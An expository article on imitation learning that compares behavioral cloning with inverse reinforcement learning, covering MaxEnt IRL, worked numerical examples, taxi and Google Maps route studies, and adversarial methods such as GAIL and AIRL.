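# Learning from Demonstrations: Inferring a Reward or Inferring a Policy

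## Two ways to learn from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a skill from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert is often a person, such as a driver or someone steering a robot arm by remote control, but it can also be another program. Researchers also call it imitation learning or apprenticeship learning. It has two main approaches. In policy inference, the machine learns what to do in each situation. In reward inference, it works out what the expert was trying to achieve, expresses that as a numerical score, and then searches for the behavior that scores best. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the first as asking how an expert solves a task and the second as asking why the expert behaves that way.

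Demonstrations matter because the usual alternative, reinforcement learning, requires somebody to write a function that rates each outcome before training can start. The program then uses those ratings to improve by trial and error. The function is easy to write for chess: 1 for a win, -1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. It is harder to write for driving. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed some of what a highway driver trades off (following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane) and said that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down the weights. A badly written function can also reward the wrong behavior. *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of course notes on robot autonomy, gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for every piece of trash it collects,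 and so throws trash back on the ground to pick it up again.

### The vocabulary, on a highway

For a car on a three-lane highway, the *state*, $s$, is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next: the car's lane and speed, and the positions and speeds of the cars around it. An *action*, $a$, is what the driver does at one moment, such as braking or moving left. The *dynamics*, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability that state $s'$ follows when the driver takes action $a$ in state $s$. Ice on the road changes the dynamics, because the same press on the brake now leads to a different state, but it doesn't change the driver's aims.

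A *trajectory* is a full sequence of states and actions, here a whole drive. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of what an expert observed and did. Observations can contain less information than the full state (a camera does not show what is behind a truck), but the basic theory ignores this difference. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in every state.

A *reward function*, $r(s,a)$, scores each moment. It might give 1 point for every second at a reasonable speed and take away 100 for a collision. The *return* adds these scores up over time, with later ones counting for less:

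$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the driver values later rewards relative to immediate ones. If $\gamma = 0.9$ per second, a 100-point collision penalty ten seconds away counts as about 35 points now, and if $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts as about 90. States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return in an MDP.

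### The two problems

Behavioral cloning (BC) is the plainest form of policy inference. Given a set $D$ of state-action pairs from the demonstrations, it picks the policy that assigns the highest probability to what the expert did:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

This is supervised learning, the same technique that trains a program to label photographs, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, engineers often minimize the squared difference between the predicted and demonstrated angles, which is equivalent if the error is modeled as a bell curve. The formula includes neither the dynamics nor a reward. Cloning copies the expert's good and bad habits alike. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it does not assume the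 expert acted well.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same demonstrations and looks for a reward function that explains them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for MDPs as one of extracting a reward from observed, optimal behavior. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. The reward must then satisfy

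$$V_r(\pi_E) \ge V_r(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because it makes every policy optimal. Many nontrivial rewards pass too, so the test alone cannot identify the one the expert had in mind. It is also too strict for real people. One pointless lane change by an otherwise sensible driver would rule out every reward that penalizes pointless lane changes even slightly.

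Most current methods therefore assume a *soft-optimal* expert, one who maximizes reward plus entropy (a measure of how spread out the choices are). Such an expert takes better actions more often but none with certainty:

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q_r(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q_r(s,a')}$$

Here $Q_r(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and acting soft-optimally afterwards, with the entropy of those later choices counted as a bonus. If braking beats swerving by 1 point of $Q_r$, the expert brakes about 2.7 times as often as swerving; if by 5 points, about 150 times. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this assumption to treat IRL as a maximum-likelihood problem, just as cloning is. With the dynamics held fixed it comes down to

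$$\hat{r} = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi_r(a \mid s).$$

The two objectives now look almost identical, but cloning adjusts the policy directly, while IRL adjusts the reward. To check a candidate reward against the data, IRL must first work out how a soft-optimal agent would behave under that reward and the environment's dynamics. This takes extra computation and either a known model of the dynamics or trial steps in the environment. But the learner gets a reward that it can, at least in principle, optimize again when the dynamics change, such as on an icy road.

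### The case for inferring a reward

Ng and Russell's best-known argument is that a reward defines a task better than a policy does. They called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Abbeel and Ng repeated the idea four years later and called it a presupposition on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests. That description is fair, because people find the idea a plausible starting point and its parts can be tested.

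A simulation by Abbeel and Ng shows how succinct a reward can be compared with a policy. Their agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so a policy had to specify what to do in each of 16,384 cells. The reward depended only on which of 64 large blocks the agent was in, and most blocks had a reward of zero, so a few numbers were enough to generate the whole policy. But Abbeel and Ng had chosen to describe the reward in terms of those blocks, and without such a choice a reward need not be short. Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application of IRL is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, which other researchers fitted to 110 million trips. The model has 360 million parameters, but it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent, so a reward can be useful without being succinct.

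The argument about transfer is stronger. *Imitation Learning* illustrates it with a driver who crosses a city as fast as possible. A cloned policy might record that the driver turns right at a certain intersection, but that doesn't help at an intersection the driver never visited. A learner that infers a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied little over the years, so past behavior alone was a poor guide to what Danes would do under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives.

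An inferred reward may also let a machine do better than its teacher, since an optimizer can find a route that serves the driver's aims better than the one the driver chose. Some researchers want the reward for its own sake. Ng and Russell, for example, mentioned studying what an animal or other natural system is optimizing, which copying its behavior doesn't explain.

All of this depends on recovering a reward close enough to the true one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) starts from Ng and Russell's claim and observes that, because many rewards fit the same behavior, it is unclear whether an inferred one will lead to the right behavior once the dynamics change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is similarly cautious, saying that a reward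 can transfer "in principle".

### The case for going straight to the policy

A robot needs a policy to fold shirts, whether or not it infers a reward first. On the cloning view, the reward is therefore an unnecessary step, and it is harder to learn than the policy. The demonstrations already contain the actions, but a learner that infers a reward has to solve an ambiguous inference problem and then use reinforcement learning to derive a policy from the reward.

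Inferring a reward can take much more computation than inferring a policy. Rawat and Rust note that it requires solving the MDP repeatedly, and that one pass of the simplest solution method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. If each of a robot's six joint angles is divided into ten steps, there are a million states, so a single pass takes about a trillion operations per action. Neural networks avoid such grids by approximating the answer, but the approximation introduces errors. Fu and colleagues, who favor reward inference, conceded in 2017 that IRL methods had generally been less efficient than direct imitation and had not scaled to equally complex tasks. On training time, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that supervised learning follows the expert's actions directly, while reinforcement learning may need thousands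 or millions of trial steps.

Abbeel and Ng proved a result for an IRL method that also supports cloning, because it shows that a machine can match an expert's performance without knowing the expert's reward. They described each state by a list of features (is the car in the middle lane, has it just hit something) and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of these. If a policy produces nearly the same average discounted feature totals as the expert, it earns nearly the same return whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm finds such a policy, though they said it may never recover the expert's reward. The guarantee covers only the environment of the demonstrations. On an icy road the expert would drive differently, so the old feature totals may be the wrong target.

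When behavioral cloning fails, its defenders often blame the structure of the policy rather than the lack of a reward. A network that predicts one average action does badly where experts sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, because the average runs into the obstacle. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) greatly improved results on simulated and real robots by changing the policy's structure, without using a reward. They concluded that this structure is a significant bottleneck in behavioral cloning.

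Much of the disagreement therefore depends on where the machine will work. The case for inferring a reward first is weak if the machine will face the same conditions as in the demonstrations, but doing so may be the only option if conditions will change in ways no demonstrator can show in advance.

### Four algorithms

Four algorithms span most of the range between these positions. Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, fits a reward under the soft-optimal model. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls the causal version of MaxEnt IRL the most popular formulation of IRL. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu and colleagues, trains a classifier to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's and extracts a reward from the classifier. A diffusion policy, from Chi and colleagues,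 is a form of behavioral cloning that refines random noise over several steps into a short sequence of actions, or *action chunk*. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains its policy on imagined trajectories inside a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action.

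| Algorithm | Demonstrations needed | Reward needed | Interaction needed | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt IRL | Yes | No, though the basic version needs features to build one from | None with known dynamics; otherwise trial trajectories | A reward and a soft-optimal policy for it |
| AIRL | Yes | No | Yes, new trajectories in every round of training | A reward and a policy |
| Diffusion policy | Yes | No | None during training | A policy that produces action chunks |
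| DreamerV3 | No | Yes, from the environment | Yes, throughout training | A policy, plus the world model behind it |

Unlike the other methods here, DreamerV3 does not learn from demonstrations. Hafner and colleagues stress that it learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data. It does, however, need a reward. One of its components is called the "reward predictor", which could be confused with IRL, but this network trains on reward values that the environment has already supplied. It estimates the same reward for imagined situations and infers nothing about a demonstrator's aims. DreamerV3 belongs on the policy side of the comparison only because it produces a policy. It could also carry out the second half of reward inference, optimizing a reward once another method has found one.

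### What "robust" means

Both camps call their methods robust, and they often mean different things by it.

Hafner and colleagues use "robustness" mostly to mean stable training. Their "robustness techniques" keep learning stable when rewards and inputs vary widely in size, so the same settings work for more than 150 tasks. The algorithm still learns each benchmark from its own rewards and experience, so it doesn't produce a single policy that can handle all the tasks. Chi and colleagues also claim stable training for diffusion policies. They contrast it with implicit behavioral cloning, an earlier cloning method whose success rate rose and fell during training, which made it hard to choose a version to use.

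Chi and colleagues also use the word for *recovery from mistakes* and disturbances while the policy is running. In one test, the experimenters shifted a T-shaped block by hand while a robot was pushing it toward a target, and the robot at once began pushing from the opposite side. In another, they waved a hand in front of the camera for three seconds, and the robot jittered but finished the job. Recovery matters especially for cloning, where small mistakes can lead the learner into situations the expert never showed and so cause larger mistakes. But the shifted block still slid and turned as it had in the demonstrations, so that test changed the state the robot faced and not the dynamics.

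Fu and colleagues are concerned with *coping with a changed environment*. They call a reward robust if optimizing it under different dynamics still yields the right behavior, for instance on a robot whose body moves differently from the demonstrator's. This sense is the closest to Ng and Russell's claim, and success with a shifted block doesn't show whether a learner can cope with such a change. A reward does not choose actions by itself, so the learner needs a second round of learning to optimize it in the new environment, usually with new interaction there. A cloned policy ordinarily has to cope with the change without retraining.

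## Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

MaxEnt IRL builds on Abbeel and Ng's result that a learner can match an expert's return by matching the expert's average feature totals. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals of a trajectory $\tau$. For a walk across a field, these might be the number of steps and the number of muddy patches. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, the trajectory's return is $w \cdot f(\tau)$. (A walk is short, so there is no need to discount.) A learner that follows each trajectory with probability $P(\tau)$ matches the expert's average totals, $f_E$, when

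$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, f(\tau) = f_E.$$

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this condition does not determine a unique policy, because many policies produce the same feature totals. When the expert makes mistakes, usually no single optimal policy reproduces the expert's feature averages, so the learner has to mix several policies, and many different mixtures can match them. Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among these mixtures.

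Suppose walkers can take either of two dry routes, each four steps long. The routes have identical features, so a learner can match the walkers' feature totals by always going left, always going right, or splitting its trips in any proportion. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to pick the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. Here that is an even split, since any other would assume a preference that the features don't support. Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal justification, which is that if an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the one with the most entropy minimizes the expected log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens.

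### From entropy to a reward

The problem is now to maximize the entropy $-\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log P(\tau)$ while matching the features and keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint: a list $w$, with one entry per feature, and a number $\lambda$ for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w \cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0,$$

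and therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(w \cdot f(\tau')).$$

The multipliers that enforce the match also act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its return. A reward of zero everywhere no longer explains every set of demonstrations, because it would make all trajectories equally likely, and experts rarely act at random.

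To find the weights, the learner maximizes the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which simplifies to

$$L(w) = w \cdot f_E - \log Z(w), \qquad \nabla L(w) = f_E - \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, f(\tau).$$

The gradient is the experts' feature totals minus the model's. If the experts crossed less mud than the model predicts, the weight on mud goes down. The gradient is zero exactly when the totals match, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy give the same answer. When the dynamics are deterministic, $L$ is concave, so it has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

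### The algorithm

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so a program can't list them all. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this with two sweeps through the states, much as route planners do. With deterministic dynamics, each round of learning has four steps:

1. **Backward pass.** Starting from the destination, where $V = 0$, work back through the states. For an action $a$ that leads from $s$ to $s'$, compute $Q(s,a) = w \cdot f(s) + V(s')$, and then $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. This "soft" value takes account of every route onward from $s$, with better routes counting for more.
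2. **Policy.** Set $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$.
3. **Forward pass.** Place the expert's starting probabilities on the map and move them along according to $\pi$, one time step after another. Adding up over time gives $D(s)$, the expected number of visits to each state.
4. **Weight update.** Set $w \leftarrow w + \alpha \left( f_E - \sum_s D(s) f(s) \right)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.

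The rounds continue until the model's totals nearly match the expert's. The first three steps make up a complete planning problem, which behavioral cloning does not have to solve.

### A worked example

Three routes cross a field. In ten recorded walks, people took the short, muddy one three times, the middle one six times and the long one once.

| Route | Steps | Muddy patches | Share in the demonstrations | Predicted share once the mud dries |
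|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1 | 30% | 84% |
| Middle | 4 | 0 | 60% | 14% |
| Long | 6 | 0 | 10% | 2% |

The walkers averaged 3.6 steps and 0.3 muddy patches. With all weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third, which yields averages of 4 steps and 0.33 patches. These exceed the walkers' averages by 0.4 and 0.03, so the first update (with $\alpha = 0.5$) sets a penalty of 0.2 per step and about 0.02 per muddy patch. The model now gives the muddy shortcut a probability of 47 percent, compared with 30 percent for the walkers, so the next update raises the penalty for mud.

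This example is small enough to work out the final costs by hand. The middle route is two steps shorter than the long one and six times as popular, so two steps cost $\ln 6$ and one step costs $\ln 6 / 2 = 0.896$. The short route saves another two steps, so without the mud it would be six times as popular as the middle one. It is only half as popular, so the mud must account for a factor of 12. The mud therefore costs $\ln 12 = 2.485$, about as much as 2.8 extra steps.

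When the mud dries, that cost disappears, but the rest of the inferred reward transfers to the new conditions. The probabilities of the three routes are now in the ratio 36 to 6 to 1, so the model predicts that about 84 percent of walkers will take the short one. A policy that copied the route frequencies would still send 30 percent that way, because no demonstration showed a dry shortcut.

The prediction of 84 percent depends on which features and routes the modeler includes, though. The short route might also be steep, and walkers might have been avoiding the hill. Or suppose there had been two middle routes, both dry and four steps long, and the six walkers had split evenly between them. The averages would still be 3.6 steps and 0.3 patches, but the fitted costs would fall to 0.549 per step and 1.099 for mud, and the predicted share for the dry shortcut would fall from 84 to 56 percent.

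### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. Their map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 road segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and sharpness of turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403, giving the model only the start and the destination.

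The route predicted by MaxEnt IRL overlapped with the real one for 78.8 percent of the distance on average, compared with 72.4 percent for the fastest route and 75.3 percent for an earlier IRL method. The earlier method looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route scores higher than every alternative by a margin, which is awkward when drivers are inconsistent. MaxEnt IRL also got at least 90 percent of the route right on 53 percent of trips, compared with 43 percent for the fastest route. Rawat and Rust overstate the result when they write that the study correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of paths, since that figure is the average overlap.

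The closest competing model, at 77.3 percent, was one in which the driver compares only the best route available after each possible turn. If there are three equally good routes and two share their first road, this model gives the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. MaxEnt IRL gives each a third, because its backward pass adds up all the routes beyond a turn. Ziebart and colleagues regarded the uneven split as a defect. That is reasonable if drivers compare whole routes, but a driver who decides one junction at a time might well produce an uneven split.

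Rawat and Rust show that the causal version of MaxEnt IRL gives the same choice probabilities as dynamic discrete choice models, which economists have used since the 1980s. In the economists' models, a driver always makes the best choice, but partly for reasons the researcher can't see, such as a passenger's request. Gleave and Toyer instead describe departures from the best action as random mistakes. Both accounts can fit the same data equally well. But if the departures were mistakes, a machine that uses the reward should always take the highest-scoring route, whereas if they had hidden reasons, that route will sometimes be wrong for the passenger.

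### When outcomes are random

On a road map, turning left always leads to the same street. Many environments are less predictable, and the trajectory formula then runs into trouble. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues dealt with chance by imagining all its outcomes fixed in advance. Given any one set of outcomes, the world is deterministic and the formula applies, so the prediction is an average over all the sets. Each set needs its own normalizing constant, which generally makes the calculation intractable. They therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behavior and used a single constant:

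$$P(\tau) \approx \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(w)} \prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The formula can overpredict risky choices. For example, suppose a walker can cross a stream by a bridge, which loses 3 points, or over ice that has an even chance of holding. Crossing the ice loses 1 point if it holds and 9 if it breaks, or 5 on average, so the bridge is better. But the formula gives the ice a weight of $0.5e^{-1} + 0.5e^{-9} = 0.184$ and the bridge only $e^{-3} = 0.050$, so it predicts that the walker chooses the ice 79 percent of the time. Almost all of the ice's weight comes from the outcome where it holds. Even an infinite penalty for falling through would leave the prediction at 79 percent, so a learner trying to fit cautious walkers would have to distort some other penalty. Computing the average exactly still gives 44 percent, because that calculation treats the walker as knowing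 beforehand whether the ice will hold.

The solution came two years later from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the environment's randomness as well as the expert's, so maximizing it favors actions with uncertain results. *Causal entropy* counts only the uncertainty in each action, given what the expert knows at the time:

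$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

Maximizing this while matching the features changes one line of the backward pass. The approximate formula and the causal one are, respectively,

$$Q(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a) + \log \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \exp V(s'),$$

$$Q(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

The causal version takes the ordinary average of the possible outcomes' values. The weights in the example become $e^{-5}$ for the ice and $e^{-3}$ for the bridge, and the walker risks the ice 12 percent of the time. If each action has only one possible result, the two lines are identical, so the Pittsburgh study didn't need the correction. The causal version describes a soft-optimal expert. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to very large populations of interacting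 agents.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested causal entropy on a simulated helicopter, using five short flights by a deliberately noisy controller trying to hover. The margin-based method did poorly because no cost function made such flights optimal. Causal entropy recovered a cost function whose best controller performed at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs, and often better. This supports the claim that a machine can outperform its demonstrator, but the test was favorable because the simulator's dynamics were linear and the researchers knew the mathematical form of the true cost function.

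### Errors in the original algorithm

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found that the published algorithm did not correctly compute the model's feature totals under random dynamics. A revised version from 2010 had the same problem, and Ziebart confirmed to them that both versions were approximate. In the stream example, the trajectory formula gives extra weight to good outcomes, so the ice holds in more than 99.9 percent of the trajectories that cross it. In the revised forward pass, however, the ice breaks half the time. The backward and forward passes therefore assume different chances of the ice breaking, which makes the gradient wrong.

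Snoswell and colleagues wrote an exact algorithm and compared it with the earlier ones on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player slips at random. They measured how much value an agent loses by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one. With 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm had an average error of 55.2, compared with 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for the revision. The optimism about ice remains, because the trajectory formula still predicts that 79 percent of walkers cross the stream on foot, even when it is computed exactly. Causal entropy
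 changes the formula.

They also used 19,359 taxi trips from Porto. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than choosing the shortest one, but the 2008 algorithm did much worse than that rule. The road map was deterministic, so random dynamics can't explain the poor result. One possible cause is an error in the printed 2008 algorithm, whose forward pass swaps the state a driver leaves with the state the driver enters. The revision corrected this. Snoswell and colleagues note that most online implementations followed the published algorithms, so poor results from one of them may be weak evidence against MaxEnt IRL itself.

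### The cost of planning, and deeper rewards

Even a correct implementation has to solve a planning problem at every update. Training one Porto model took about eight hours on a 24-core workstation. The basic method also needs known dynamics and a list of every state, so it can't be used on most robots. Adversarial versions, including AIRL, avoid these requirements by estimating the gradient from sampled trajectories.

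Another limitation is that somebody has to choose the features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that has parameters $\theta$. Their gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \left( D_E(s) - D(s) \right) \frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first part compares the expert's visits to each state, $D_E(s)$, with the model's. A positive difference means the state's reward should rise. Backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, then computes how to change the parameters. On simulated tasks where 30 percent of the demonstrated actions were random, the method did about as well as the best existing ones on an established benchmark and better on a new one with a more complex reward. The method still requires planning, and the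 search can now get stuck at a local maximum because $L$ is no longer concave in the parameters.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) is the clearest test of whether this kind of planning can work at scale. The road network had about 200 million states. The demonstrations were trips that people made over two weeks with navigation switched on, and the average car trip covered 9.7 kilometers and about 100 road segments. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. Training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years (the work of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years), spread over many machines.

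Google had a practical reason to infer a reward rather than a policy. A table of rewards needs one number for each road and turn, whatever the destination. A policy needs a separate choice of turn for each possible destination, so a table of policies grows with the square of the number of states. Google can also calculate the rewards once, store them, and use a fast search to find the best route for each request, whereas a learned policy would have to run at every step of every route. In this application, a reward therefore takes less storage and computation to use after training than a policy does, and it transfers easily to new destinations.

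Ordinary MaxEnt IRL was slow and sometimes failed. Drivers can go around in circles, so the formula adds up infinitely many routes, and the sum stays finite only if longer routes become unlikely faster than they become numerous. For example, if every junction offers three ways to keep driving, each segment must lower a route's score by more than $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. Barnes and colleagues designed a hybrid that uses the soft calculation for the next few steps and assumes the single best route after that. With ten soft steps, it trained 70 percent faster than MaxEnt IRL and was slightly more accurate. They suggest that people may plan similarly, considering many options nearby and only a rough route beyond.

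The table shows the share of test trips in nine metropolitan areas for which the predicted route exactly matched the traveler's. All four learned rewards use the hybrid algorithm.

| Basis for choosing the route | Driving | Mopeds and other two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned reward: weighted features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
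| Learned reward: neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Learned reward: a separate value for each road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Learned reward: neural network plus separate values | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The reported improvements of 16 to 24 percent are relative to the hand-tuned penalties. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent. This is a substantial gain on a strict test, but about half of the predictions still differed somewhere from the real trip. The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference. With the same reward model, MaxEnt IRL reached 50.1 percent in the nine areas and the hybrid reached 50.3 percent.

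Most of the improvement came from the separate values for road segments, which account for nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters. Some of these values correct errors in the map. For example, the map wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large bonus that cancels the penalty. The bonus improves the recommendations, but it doesn't reflect drivers' preferences and doesn't help on any other road. The learned reward carries over well to new destinations but much less well to other regions, where the regional rewards lost accuracy in tests by Barnes and colleagues.

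The study provides limited evidence about the choice between rewards and policies, for two reasons. It compared its method only with hand-designed rules and other IRL methods, not with a cloned policy. The travelers were also using a navigation app, so some of their routes may reflect the app's earlier suggestions as well as their own preferences.

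## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and rewards that transfer

Adversarial methods replace the planning step of MaxEnt IRL with trial and error. A learner acts in the environment, and a classifier learns to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's. The learner then adjusts its behavior so that the classifier makes more mistakes. This setup comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from photographs.

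### How a classifier can replace planning

The walkers crossing the muddy field took the short route 30 percent of the time, the middle one 60 percent and the long one 10 percent. Suppose a learner starts by taking each route a third of the time, and a classifier sees equal numbers of the walkers' trips and the learner's. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that a walker follows trajectory $\tau$, and $q(\tau)$ the probability that the learner does. The best estimate of the chance that a given trip came from a walker is

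$$D(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{p(\tau) + q(\tau)}, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad p(\tau) = q(\tau)\,\frac{D(\tau)}{1 - D(\tau)}.$$

For the middle route, $D$ is 0.643, so the odds $D/(1-D)$ are 1.8. Multiplying them by the learner's probability of one third gives back 0.6. Under MaxEnt IRL, the logarithm of $p(\tau)$ is the route's return minus the constant $\log Z$. These logarithms are -1.20, -0.51 and -2.30 for the short, middle and long routes. The middle route's logarithm is higher than the long route's by 1.79, or $\ln 6$, which matches the penalty for two extra steps in the full MaxEnt calculation. Here, the result required only a classifier and the learner's probabilities, with no sum over routes.

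Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, worked this out in general. They built the learner's known probability into the classifier, which leaves only the return $R_\theta$ and the constant $Z$ to learn:

$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z}{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z + q(\tau)}.$$

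They proved that training this classifier follows the same gradient as a sample-based version of MaxEnt IRL, and that the learner's objective is equivalent to maximizing return plus entropy. The learner still has to find a good policy for the current reward, but it now uses reinforcement learning, which needs trial steps instead of a model of the dynamics. The policy only has to improve a little between reward updates.

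### GAIL: matching the expert without keeping a reward

A machine that only needs to act may not need a reward at all. Ho and Ermon (2016) supported this view in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* with a theorem about the causal form of MaxEnt IRL. If IRL can choose any reward function and reinforcement learning then optimizes it, the resulting policy visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. The reward, like the weights in MaxEnt IRL, serves as a set of multipliers that enforce this match, so a learner can aim for the match directly.

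With few demonstrations, an exact match would be a poor target, because the learner would have to avoid every situation that the recordings happened to miss. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a classifier to measure the mismatch more gently. If $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, GAIL solves

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

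where $\lambda$ sets the weight on entropy. In each round the classifier trains on the expert's steps and the learner's, and the policy then takes a small reinforcement learning step with $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$ as its reward.

On most of the simulated robots that Ho and Ermon tried, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. With a humanoid, it matched the expert every time, while behavioral cloning never got above 60 percent. Cloning did better on a simple arm-reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL required about as many steps of interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert from the true reward.

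When training succeeds, the learner behaves like the expert, and no classifier can tell them apart better than by guessing. $D$ is then 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward is always $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. A new agent trained on this reward would learn nothing about the task. The classifier was useful during training because it detected differences between the learner and the expert, and those differences are now gone.

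### AIRL's classifier and training loop

AIRL keeps a reward by putting the learner's probability back into the classifier. Fu and colleagues first tried the version that Finn and colleagues had described in theory, which they called GAN-GCL, and found that it learned badly on everything except a pendulum. Its classifier judges whole trajectories, so it has few examples to learn from and easily overfits. AIRL's classifier judges single steps:

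$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $f$ is a function to learn, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learner's current policy, whose value the program simply fills in. Training repeats four steps:

1. **Act.** Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. **Classify.** Adjust $f$ so that $D$ is high on the expert's steps and low on the learner's.
3. **Score.** Give each of the learner's steps the reward $\log D - \log(1 - D)$. The two denominators cancel, which leaves $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$.
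4. **Improve.** Update the policy for this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

The average of $-\log \pi$ is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximizes $f$ plus entropy, as a soft-optimal agent with reward $f$ would. For the second step, Fu and colleagues also kept samples from the previous 20 rounds. A classifier trained only on samples from the latest policy can lose what it learned from earlier, less skilled ones, and a new agent starting from scratch needs that information.

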